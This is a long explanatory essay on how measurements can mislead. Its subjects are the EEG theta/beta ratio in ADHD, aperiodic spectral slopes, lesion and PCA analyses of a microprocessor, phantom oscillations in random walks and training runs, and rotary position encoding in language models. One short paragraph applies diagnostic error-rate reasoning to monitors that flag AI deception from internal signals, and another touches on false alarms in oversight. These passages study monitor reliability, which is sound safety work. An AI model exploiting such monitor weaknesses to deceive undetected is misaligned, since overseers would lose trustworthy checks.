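An earlier meta-analysis, by Snyder and Hall in 2006, reported an effect size of 3.08 and inferred that the test would have a sensitivity and specificity of 94 percent. Their result differs from Arns's partly because they divided the difference between the groups by the spread of the control group alone, which was small in the early studies. In the 1999 data, the difference of 4.3 equals 5.4 standard deviations of the controls, but only about 1.5 standard deviations when the calculation includes the spread of both groups.

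Converting an effect size into an accuracy is also unsafe. If both groups have normal distributions with the same spread, and the cut-off lies halfway between their averages, then sensitivity and specificity both equal Φ(d/2), where d is the effect size and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An effect size of 3.08 does then give 94 percent. But Arns and colleagues point out that real groups often have unequal spreads and that the two error rates usually differ, so no general conversion exists.

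Even under those favourable assumptions, a test with an effect size of 0.62 classifies only 62 percent of children correctly. Suppose a clinic tests 200 children, half of whom have ADHD. The test would flag 62 children who have it and 38 who don't. A positive result raises the chance of ADHD from 50 to 62 percent, which is little help to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe medication. In a study of thousands of children, a difference of this size between the groups would still be highly statistically significant.

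Neurologists rejected the test mainly because of its error rates. The American Academy of Neurology's *The Utility of EEG Theta/Beta Power Ratio in ADHD Diagnosis* (2016) relied on two studies of the highest quality grade, in which 19 of 185 participants were misidentified. It called a false-positive rate above 5 percent unacceptable and warned that a wrong diagnosis could cause significant harm. It advised clinicians not to replace a standard evaluation with the test. It also advised against using the ratio to confirm a diagnosis outside research, a use the FDA had authorised. The Academy reaffirmed its advice in October 2022.

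The emphasis on false positives is odd, because most of the 19 errors were probably missed cases. The 2008 study, the larger of the two, had 97 ADHD patients and 62 others. Its reported sensitivity of 87 percent and specificity of 94 percent imply about 13 missed cases and 4 false alarms. Its false-positive rate of 6 percent is only just above the limit.

The Academy's other objections are stronger. The two studies excluded patients taking more than one medication, did not check for sleep deprivation, and gave no ratios for conditions that resemble ADHD. Drowsiness, medication and many neurological disorders can raise theta. Newson and Thiagarajan found the same general pattern in several psychiatric disorders, and they also note that the results for ADHD are inconsistent in adults.

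The same distinctions apply to monitoring an AI system. If an internal signal is higher on average when models deceive, there is a group difference, but treating a high value as proof that a particular answer is deceptive is a diagnostic claim. Anyone who relies on the signal also needs to know how often it is wrong on the inputs the monitor will receive.

### The slope beneath the bands

The ratio may not measure theta and beta rhythms, because it also picks up the aperiodic component, the slope of the power spectrum beneath any peaks. Along this slope, power falls roughly as 1/fˣ, where f is frequency and a larger x means a steeper fall. Donoghue, Schaworonkow and Voytek, in *Methodological considerations for studying neural oscillations*, put x between 0 and 4 in most neural recordings.

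A spectrum with no peaks at all shows how much the slope matters. Take theta as 4 to 8 Hz and beta as 13 to 30 Hz, and compare the mean power in each. When x is 1, the mean power between frequencies a and b is

ln(b/a) / (b − a)

This gives 0.173 for theta and 0.049 for beta, a ratio of about 3.5. When x is 1.5, the formula becomes

2(1/√a − 1/√b) / (b − a)

The values are now 0.0732 and 0.01115, and the ratio is about 6.6. This increase is about as large as the gap between the groups in the 2008 study, although neither spectrum contains a theta or beta rhythm. The ratio also depends on how beta is defined. Using 13 to 21 Hz, as several of the clinical studies do, lowers the first ratio from 3.5 to 2.9 for the same signal.

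Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, used a method known as spectral parameterisation to separate the slope from the peaks. It models the logarithm of power as a sloping line plus a bell-shaped curve for each peak:

log P(f) = b − x log f + Σ a exp(−(f − c)² / 2w²)

Here b sets the overall height of the line, and each peak has a height a, a centre c and a width w. The software first fits the line and subtracts it. It then fits a curve to the tallest peak, removes it, and repeats until no peak stands out from the noise. Finally, it removes the peaks from the original spectrum and fits the line again.

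In simulations, changing only the slope of the spectrum, or only the frequency, width or height of a peak, could produce the same change in the ratio. In resting EEG from 111 people aged 6 to 44, the theta/beta ratio mostly reflected the slope rather than the power of theta or beta rhythms. Two children may therefore have different ratios because their slopes differ, so a high ratio is poor evidence of a slowed cortex.

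### Hundreds of analyses of the same children

*Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* (2026) tested how much the result depends on such choices. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of analytical decisions instead of picking one. This study used recordings from 1,122 young people and varied the electrodes, the band limits, the treatment of the slope and whether to include children who took medication, among other things. This gave 576 versions of each comparison.

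Boys with the inattentive form of ADHD did not differ from healthy boys in any of the 576 versions. Boys with the combined form, who are also hyperactive and impulsive, had a higher ratio in 11 versions. That is about 2 percent, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance if the versions were independent. In a second sample, 7.6 percent of versions showed a lower ratio in the inattentive group and 1.4 percent showed a higher one.

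The significant results mostly depended on the child's age, sex or alpha frequency. Some researchers adjust the bands to each child's alpha peak, because slow alpha can fall within the usual theta range and make the ratio look high. In *Challenging the Diagnostic Value of Theta/Beta Ratio*, Boxum, Voetterl and colleagues discuss the possibility that the high-ratio group includes children who merely have slow alpha.

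But adjusting the bands can make the confusion with the slope worse. Under the rule in the multiverse analysis, a child with alpha at 10 Hz has a theta band of 4 to 6 Hz and a beta band of 12 to 30 Hz. For a child with alpha at 8 Hz, the bands are 2 to 4 Hz and 10 to 30 Hz. The same pure 1/f spectrum then gives a ratio of 4.0 with the first child's bands and 6.3 with the second's. In the real recordings, the correlation between alpha frequency and the uncorrected ratio went from −0.17 with fixed bands to −0.70 with adjusted ones.

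The aperiodic slope did not reliably distinguish either ADHD group from the controls, so using it instead of the ratio would not give doctors a working test. The journal's editors therefore overstated the result when they wrote that aperiodic differences between children with ADHD and controls drive the apparent effect.

### Problems with the correction

Spectral parameterisation also requires analysts to choose settings. Donoghue and colleagues allowed up to eight peaks and ignored very small ones. The multiverse analysis allowed up to six with no minimum height, and *Excitation/Inhibition balance relates to cognitive function and gene expression*, a study of epilepsy, set no limit on the number of peaks. The frequency range matters too, because real spectra sometimes bend. If power is nearly flat at low frequencies and then falls steeply, a straight line fitted to the whole range will lie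 below the spectrum in the middle, and the software may report the gap as a peak.

The slope may also come partly from outside the brain. The heart's electrical activity reaches sensors on the head, and its spectrum also has a slope that changes with age. Schmidt, Danböck and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related changes in 'cortical' 1/f dynamics are linked to cardiac activity*, examined MEG recordings from 627 adults. They separated each recording into components and identified those that matched a simultaneous recording of the heart. They fitted the slope at many sensors and over many frequency ranges. The slope became steeper with age in 25 percent of the fits when they kept the heart components, 0.5 percent when they removed them, and 60 percent when they used only the heart components.

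Some age-related changes remained after the correction, and removing the heart components could also have removed some brain activity. The result comes from adults, so it does not show that the heart explains anything about ADHD. But Schmidt and colleagues found that the heart's signal was harder to remove from EEG than from MEG, and that only 17.1 percent of the EEG studies of aperiodic activity they surveyed mentioned removing it. In *Unveiling hidden sources of noise*, Fitzgerald, Kosik and Voytek (2024) accept that signals from the heart may partly explain changes attributed to brain ageing, although Voytek helped develop the method at issue. Movement is a more direct concern in ADHD, because children who fidget more can have a steeper slope simply because they are moving.

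A more basic objection is that the slope and the peaks may not be separate. In the energy cascade that Besosa and colleagues propose, the slope arises from the same neural loops as the rhythms. If so, changing a slow rhythm would also change the slope, and subtracting the slope would remove part of the rhythm's effect. Even researchers who reject this account have to decide how the slope and the peaks combine.

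The formula adds the background and the rhythm on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies them in ordinary units. Suppose that at 6 Hz the background has a power of 1 and a theta rhythm adds another 1. The total is twice the background. If the background doubles and the rhythm stays the same, the total is 3, only 1.5 times the background, so the method estimates a weaker rhythm. This is correct if rhythms scale with the background, but misleading if the two add in ordinary units. A good fit to a single spectrum can't show which is true, because either model can describe the same curve.

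Studies that use the correction do not always attribute EEG changes to the slope. *Resting-state EEG signatures of Alzheimer's disease*, for example, attributed the changes in that disease to rhythms. To learn whether the slope and rhythms reflect separate processes in the brain, researchers would need to change one by a known mechanism and check whether the other stays the same.

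## Brain-like rhythms found in a microprocessor and in random data

Neuroscientists can rarely check a functional label against the brain's true design, because nobody knows that design. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience's standard methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The chip only started each game up, and nobody played them.

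### What the methods found in the chip

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. All three games failed this test for 1,560 transistors, two failed for 200, and only one failed for 186. Forcing any of the other 1,565 transistors on made no difference.

Some of the 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, but a researcher who didn't know the design might call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Lesioning them shows that Donkey Kong uses them. It also seems to show that only Donkey Kong does, because the two other games are unaffected, yet a fourth game that needed the same adder would fail too. A researcher could easily make the same mistake with a language model, when ablating one part spoils one of the three tasks they happened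 to test.

To imitate a local field potential, Jonas and Kording added up the switching of all the transistors around a point on the chip, giving nearby ones more weight, and smoothed the total over time. The result looked much like a brain recording. Power fell as frequency rose, and different regions of the chip had different rhythms. Some researchers take regional rhythms in the brain as a clue to how areas communicate, but Jonas and Kording call the particular frequencies and locations of the chip's rhythms epiphenomena, because they result from the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

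They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns, with no negative amounts. They chose six patterns because they had found by hand that six were the easiest to interpret, and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock in the opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A weak match among 150 pairs could easily be chance, but these three were strong.

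This method therefore found real and important parts of the chip. But it did not show what the chip does between clock ticks, and it could not distinguish the clock, which the whole chip depends on, from the regional rhythms, which are by-products. Telling them apart would require stopping each one and seeing what happens.

Other methods gave both true and false results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to brightness. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) influence the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the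 decoder that work independently.

### Replies to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs from a brain, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and they could record all of it.

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes the better objection that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules as a chip does. Jonas and Kording judged the methods by whether they recovered the chip's hierarchy, which may be the wrong standard for a brain. But labels such as "Donkey Kong transistor" are wrong however the brain is organised.

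The study arguably tested a naive use of the methods, because starting a video game involves many functions at once, whereas neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, though they doubt that any task can isolate a single function of the brain. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the aim as exposing weaknesses in what counts as understanding in such analyses, and the study achieves that.

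### How smooth data turn into sine waves

The chip's rhythms were real, since groups of transistors did switch at regular intervals, but principal component analysis (PCA) can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. Maxwell Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations" in 2023. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording's 2023 commentary on Shinn's paper, explains that they arise when data change smoothly over time or space, or when the recordings contain the same signal at different delays.

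The reason is mathematical. Suppose a researcher has many recordings, each with n time points, and runs PCA to find the patterns over time that account for most of the variance. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which means that multiplying one by the matrix returns the same pattern, only larger or smaller. Assume that the covariance between two time points depends only on the gap d between them, and call it c(d). To keep the calculation simple, assume too that time wraps around, so that the last point is next to the first. Now multiply the matrix by a cosine wave that completes k cycles, so that ω = 2πk/n:

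Σ c(d) cos(ω(i + d)) = [Σ c(d) cos(ωd)] cos(ωi)

Each sum runs over all the gaps d. The sine terms cancel because the covariance is the same for a gap forwards as for the same gap backwards. This leaves the original cosine multiplied by the factor in brackets, which is the variance along that component. The components are therefore sine and cosine waves whatever c is, even if nothing in the data repeats.

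Slow waves come first in smooth data because both have similar neighbouring values. For eight time points in a loop, each with a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.5 with its two neighbours and none with the rest, the factor for a wave with k cycles is 1 + cos(2πk/8). This gives 1.71 for one cycle, 1 for two and 0.29 for three. Real recordings have a beginning and an end, so their components only approximate sine waves, though the approximation is better for long recordings.

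Konstantin (2012), a blogger, published a short program that draws 50 random numbers, repeats each five times to make a jagged line, and creates 1,000 copies of the line, each shifted by a random amount and wrapped around at the end. Across these copies, too, the covariance between two points depends almost entirely on how far apart they are, so the principal components must be close to sine waves.

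In a brain experiment, the shift may be a small variation in how quickly an animal responds. If a response x(t) arrives later by a short time δ, then

x(t − δ) ≈ x(t) − δx′(t)

where x′(t) is the slope of the response. The trials therefore differ mainly in how much of the slope they contain, and the first component takes the slope's shape. For a single bump, the slope is positive and then negative, which looks like one cycle of a wave.

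A more specialised method may not help. Neuroscientists use jPCA to look for rotations in the activity of many neurons, but Dyer and Kording cite research in which it detected rotations that did not exist.

### PCA of a random walk

In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

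Random steps in such a space are almost at right angles to one another, so the only structure in the data comes from adding the steps up. The matrix that undoes this adding replaces each value with twice itself minus its two neighbours. Applied to a cosine that completes k half-cycles over n steps, it gives

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) cos(θt), with θ = πk/n

Here too the cosine comes back multiplied by a factor. In a long walk, the factor is close to θ², or π²k²/n². The covariance between positions is the inverse of this matrix, so the variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to π²/6, the component's share of the total variance is

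6/(π²k²)

The first three components therefore account for 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results agreed very closely with the predictions.

The plots look even more meaningful than the percentages. The first component is half a cosine cycle, so it goes from one extreme to the other. The second is a full cycle, so it returns to its starting value. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, and plotting the third against the first gives a smooth S-shaped curve. These are Lissajous curves, the figures traced when one wave sets the horizontal position and another sets the vertical. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* shows the effect developing as dimensions are added. A 5-dimensional walk still looks random, but a 500-dimensional walk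 appears to follow a planned route.

In a long random walk through a high-dimensional space, two principal components explain three quarters of the variance and trace a neat curve. Finding the same pattern in other data is therefore not enough to show that the underlying process is simple or has a direction.

### Training runs and layers

Researchers often visualise training by saving a network's weights at intervals and running PCA on the snapshots. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a researcher who found unexplained oscillations and Lissajous curves this way. It also notes that a 1994 book on human genetics reported periodic effects in its PCA of genetic data.

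Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formula with the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the network's curves strongly resembled those of a random walk, so the parabola is not evidence that training has a direction. The one clear difference was that the first component explained more variance than the formula predicts, especially near the end of training, which suggests that the weights were drifting steadily in one direction.

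Training changes the weights in small steps, so their path is smooth whether or not the network learns anything. The path of activations across layers is also smooth, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *The purposeful drunkard* describes researchers plotting activations layer by layer and reporting two behaviours, one that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and fades. Those are the shapes of the first two cosines. The post also describes a similar mistake that its author made with Nina Panickssery when they plotted the path of a program that explores the weights around a trained model. They took the curves to mean that the program had a hidden bias, although every other measurement suggested that it had none.

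Using a turn in the training curve as a warning of a new ability could raise false alarms in oversight, because a random walk would also produce that turn about halfway through.

### Turns that mark real stages

A curve of this kind can still coincide with something real. A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* argues that, when a network develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed, and the second tends to turn near the midpoint of development, which may be far from the middle of the training time. The commenter had proved this only in part. A rough calculation supports the weaker claim that, if the steps of a random walk vary in size, the second component turns when the walk has covered about half its total path length. The turn then shows when the model did most of its changing, but not what changed.

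Two studies of transformers linked the turn to a separate measurement. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) ran PCA on how well several models predicted individual tokens during training. The paths pivoted in the same period that the models abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. A one-layer model, which cannot form the attention heads credited with this ability, showed neither the abrupt improvement nor the pivot. It is a useful control because it also learned by small steps, which alone could have bent its path.

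In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples and predict the next value. The rules came from a fixed set of 1 to 32,768 rules or from an unlimited supply. A model could memorise the set or learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the models' paths in the PCA plot first bent towards the point that represents ridge regression, then turned towards the memorised solution. With very few rules, the paths went straight to the memorised solution, and with 362 or more they went to ridge regression and stayed there.

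If the bend came only from the smoothness of training, it should have looked much the same in every run. In the runs whose paths bent, the models' errors on unfamiliar rules, which are measured without PCA, also fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues warn that PCA of time series needs care, and their plot would be much weaker evidence without the error measurements.

### Waves in the embeddings of ordered items

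An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a word or other token. Smoothness is not automatic in embeddings, because the vectors for January and February start out random and unrelated, and only training can bring them together.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why months lie on a circle. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of these co-occurrences. Because the months also wrap around from December to January, the derivation for a ring applies directly. The embeddings consist of cosine and sine pairs, and the slowest pair forms the circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open, rippled curve, and plots of their components show Lissajous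 figures. Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords.

The distances between the months' vectors fit a circle however anyone plots them, so these waves are not an artefact of the method. But they are weak evidence of a mechanism that uses waves. Any pattern that depends only on distance breaks down into waves, so a model that has only learned which months are close together will have them. Karkada and colleagues also found that linear probes could read the year from the waves, and that adding faster waves made the reading more precise. But interventions are needed to test whether a model calculates with such waves, as some researchers propose for arithmetic.

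### The helix in a model of atomic nuclei

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) directly addressed Shinn's warning. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. Kitouni and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking the components were not phantoms.

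First, they kept only the leading components, set the rest to zero and ran the network. A fairly small number of components preserved most of the accuracy. This shows that the network uses the space these components span, but phantoms could produce the same result. PCA chooses the leading components to keep as much of the variance as possible, so removing the others changes the embeddings little. If the embeddings merely vary smoothly with the number of protons, a few slow waves will reproduce them well, and the network will still work even if no single wave means anything.

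Their second reason, which is much better, is that the components had a richer structure than phantoms would, including a split between even and odd numbers. In data that is merely smooth, slow waves come first, and a pattern that alternates between neighbours would come last because it is the fastest wave possible. The split also makes physical sense, because the standard formula for binding energy has a term for the pairing of particles. It is evidence that the network represents even and odd numbers differently, but it doesn't establish that the helix is meaningful.

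The evidence for the helix comes from Kitouni and colleagues' interventions. When they stretched it, the predictions shifted by a constant amount, and when they widened it, the downward arcs in the predictions became sharper. They linked these effects to two terms in the physicists' formula. The network therefore depends on the curve, but they had fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, and bending any smooth curve that encodes the number of protons would probably change the predictions in an orderly way. These results are enough to reject the idea that the components are meaningless, but not to show that the network represents the number of protons as something periodic.

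### Null models for smooth data

Shuffling is the most common control, but it is too weak for this problem. *Stable Neural Population Dynamics in the Regression Subspace*, a study of monkeys, shuffled its data 1,000 times each across neurons, across time, and across both, and compared how much variance the components explained. A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests a similar permutation test for interpretability. Such shuffles destroy smoothness along with everything else, so they test only whether the data have any structure.

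A random walk easily passes a test against shuffled data, even though it has no oscillation. The first principal component of a 1,000-step walk in 10,000 dimensions explains about 61 percent of the variance. If a researcher shuffles the walk's positions separately in each dimension, no component explains even 1 percent, so the result is overwhelmingly significant. For embeddings, a copy of the network with random weights is as weak a control as shuffling, because its vectors have no order either.

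A better null model is as smooth as the real data but lacks the supposed mechanism. For a training run, this could be a random walk with the same number of steps, step sizes and momentum. The type of walk affects the result. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a strong pull back towards the starting point makes the neat curves unrecognisable. For activations across layers, a researcher could keep the length of each layer's contribution but randomise its direction. For brain recordings, artificial signals can have the same power spectrum as the real ones but random phases, as in Karvat and colleagues' study of rhythmicity. If waves explain as much variance in the artificial data as in the real data, the waves in the real data are not evidence of a mechanism.

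Matching the spectrum also copies any real rhythm. If the recordings contain a true 10 Hz oscillation, the artificial signals will too, so comparing the two can't confirm it. In that case, it is better to look for a peak in the spectrum of the raw signal, before any PCA.

Another simple check is to change the length of the recording. The k-th principal component of a random walk completes k half-cycles however long the walk is, so analysing only the first half of the data halves the period of the wave, whereas a real 10 Hz rhythm stays at 10 Hz. Running PCA on only half of the elements would test the nuclear helix in the same way. If each turn still spanned the same number of protons, smoothness alone would be an unlikely explanation.

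## Frequency bands in rotary position encoding

On their own, attention scores compare a query with a key but ignore the distance between their tokens. Most current language models add this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. RoPE gives each attention head a fixed set of frequencies, which can't be artefacts because engineers built them into the model. Researchers have assigned functions to these frequencies, much as neuroscientists did with alpha and gamma waves.

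### How RoPE works

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position p, it turns the arrow of pair m by the angle pθₘ, where

θₘ = b^(−2m/d), with m = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Here d is the length of the query, and b is a constant called the base. The query and key arrows of a pair turn at the same rate, so the angle between them depends only on the distance between their tokens. The score for a query at position i and a key at position j is

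Σ |qₘ| |kₘ| cos(φₘ + (i − j)θₘ)

where φₘ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.

With d = 128 and b = 10,000, there are 64 pairs. The fastest rotates one radian per token and completes a full turn in about 6 tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000. Suppose the query and key arrows have length 1 and start by pointing the same way. The fastest pair contributes 0.54 to the score at a distance of one token, −0.99 at three and 0.96 at six. The slowest contributes more than 0.99 at every distance up to 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore use fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring positions, although their contributions repeat as the distance grows, and slow pairs to compare two tokens almost regardless of the distance between them.

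The frequencies are known exactly, unlike the boundaries of the brain's bands. Training sets the lengths and directions of the arrows, and a pair with short arrows has little influence. The open question is therefore how a trained model uses each frequency.

### High frequencies for position, low frequencies for meaning

RoPE's inventors argued that it helps because it makes attention fade with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens when queries and keys point the same way, but not when they are random. The paper proposed a different account, based on Google's Gemma 7B, in which high frequencies build heads that attend by position and low frequencies probably carry meaning. Most later work starts from this account. The paper supports different parts of it with a proof, a set of measurements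 and an ablation.

The proof concerns previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. A single head can't do this reliably without position encoding, because if the same word occurs twice in a row, both copies have the same key and get the same score, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. With RoPE, a head can make all its keys identical and offset its queries by one step of rotation, so that a query and key line up exactly when the key is one token back. Longer query and key vectors then concentrate attention on that token as strongly as desired. The proof covers only one head, and Barbero and colleagues accept that several layers could work out positions without RoPE.

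They next measured arrow lengths in Gemma on ten Shakespeare quotations. The lengths limit how much a pair can contribute to the score. In every layer, the slow pairs had much longer arrows on average than the fast pairs. Two heads in the first layer had unusually long arrows in their fast pairs, and both attended by position, one to the current token and the other to the previous one.

This is good evidence for the high-frequency half of the account. The evidence for the low-frequency half is weaker, because long arrows in the slow pairs show that a head can rely on those pairs but not that they carry meaning. Barbero and colleagues only "suspect" that they do. One head that they call semantic attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe, and it uses the highest frequencies to do so. They believe that the head uses its low band to attend to the first token of the text when there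 is no apostrophe, a pattern known as an attention sink.

For the ablation, they trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch and stopped the rotation of some pairs. They compared perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), on two datasets:

| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
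| All but the fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

As Barbero and colleagues had predicted, the models did not need the slowest rotations. But they hardly needed the fastest ones either, which fits poorly with the idea that these have a special role in attending by position. Pairs that rotate at intermediate speeds can apparently serve much of the same function.

### What determines the band a model uses

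In most of the models that researchers have examined, the longest arrows are concentrated in a narrow band of fairly slow pairs. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found such a band in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi-3 models, and predicted its location from the base and the length of the training texts. They asked which wave varies most over a text of length L. For a wave that turns ω radians per token, let x = ωL. The variance of its cosine over the text is

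V(x) = 1/2 + sin(2x)/(4x) − (sin x/x)²

Variance is near zero for a very slow wave, which barely changes within the text, and near 1/2 for a very fast one. It is greatest at x ≈ 3.66, where the wave's period is about 1.7 times the training length. The formula predicts a band at pair 38 for Llama-3 and pair 36 for Phi-3, and the measured bands were at about 43 and 37. Oka and colleagues describe the location as proved, but their derivation assumes that training favours the wave with the greatest variance.

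Training length is only part of the explanation. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, kept training length at 4,096 tokens and changed the data. They built artificial sequences from blocks of tokens that shared a hidden value, with noise added, and trained a small model to predict the token 16 places back. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the model shifted to lower frequencies.

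Their explanation is that a wave of frequency θ separates distance r from distance zero by 1 − cos(θr). This separation grows until θr reaches π and then shrinks, so two different distances can have the same separation. If the relevant information lies within W tokens, the fastest wave that keeps all those distances in order has frequency π/W. The measured frequencies fitted c/W with c = 3.02, close to π. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a one-layer model had to report whether a target lay within a window, and found a similar shift as the window widened.

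Wu and colleagues therefore reject the inference that low frequencies don't encode position. A slow wave still changes the attention score with distance, only more gradually. They also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training. With random weights, the model used all frequencies almost equally, so it must learn to concentrate on a band during training.

In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters that learned a multiplier for each pair's frequency. The fast pairs stayed near their usual frequencies, while the slowest almost stopped rotating. A single pair with a period of about 2.2 times the training length came to dominate the positional part of the attention scores and lowered the scores of distant tokens.

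Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no such dominant pair. This is compatible with Oka's finding because Karypis and colleagues measured each pair's average effect on the score at each distance, whereas Oka and colleagues measured arrow lengths. A long arrow can have little average effect if its direction varies from token to token. As with gamma, two studies that report a "band" may be measuring different things.

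The dominant pair also shows how a positional function can fail outside training conditions. It lowers scores up to a distance of about half its period, or 1.1 times the training length, and raises them at greater distances. Without adjustment, these models deteriorated faster on long texts than ordinary RoPE models. Slowing only this pair's rotation prevented the collapse.

### Removing one frequency at a time

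Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, tested which pairs a head depends on by removing one pair's contribution from the head's scores and measuring how much the head's attention changed. In a second test, they kept the pair but stopped its rotation. If this changes the head's attention, the pair's effect depends on position.

In Qwen3-4B, heads that retrieve information from earlier text depended mainly on pairs slower than the band, and stopping those pairs' rotation made little difference. Other heads often relied on pairs in the band and faster ones, whose rotation mattered. This is better evidence for Barbero's division than arrow lengths are, though many heads showed both patterns. Shi and colleagues go too far in calling the result a complete taxonomy, because their scores measure whether a pair's effect on attention depends on position, not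 what information the pair carries.

The division also has exceptions. When Oka and colleagues stopped the slowest quarter of Llama-3's pairs from rotating after training, the model's perplexity stayed at 2.29. In Phi-3, stopping only the slowest tenth raised perplexity from 2.84 to 46, perhaps because that model uses an unusual form of attention. In *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy*, Oka and Hanafusa (2026) weakened dimensions with extreme values on another frequency measure and found no statistically detectable change in accuracy.

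Some visible effects of RoPE appear to be by-products. A pair that rotates one radian per token and lines up at a distance of one token almost lines up again at seven, because the six radians in between are nearly a full turn. Plots of attention in Qwen3-8B show a previous-token head with extra lines at larger distances, and researchers have often interpreted such lines as useful structure. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang et al., 2026) limited each pair to distances within its first full turn. The extra lines disappeared, and scores on HELMET, a test of long-context ability, rose in four of five models (from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B). The change also removes other contributions at long distances, so removing the lines may not account for the whole gain.

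### A signature of previous-token heads

These studies do not show whether a pattern in the weights appears before the behaviour it accompanies, or whether the behaviour requires it. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) of the University of Tokyo tested both questions for previous-token heads.

A head's query and key weights combine into a single matrix M, and the score between tokens with vectors x and y is xᵀMy before any rotation. If M is symmetric, swapping x and y leaves the score unchanged. Li measured departures from symmetry with the eigenvalues of M, the factors by which it scales the vectors whose direction it preserves. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. A quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), has the eigenvalues i and −i. The measure is the size of the imaginary parts relative to the total:

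D = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|

D is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for the quarter turn, but random matrices are also far from symmetric. For GPT-2, Li built a null model from matrices with the same singular values as the real ones but random directions, and their D averaged about 0.61. A head with that value looks strongly rotational but may have learned nothing.

Li compared seven models with three ways of encoding position. Some add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, one uses ALiBi, which adjusts scores directly according to distance, and the others use RoPE. The table shows where the five strongest previous-token heads typically ranked on D among all the heads in their model:

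| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

All three RoPE models rank above the other four, which would happen by chance in 1 of 35 arrangements. This is the strongest result possible with seven models, though only one of the seven uses ALiBi.

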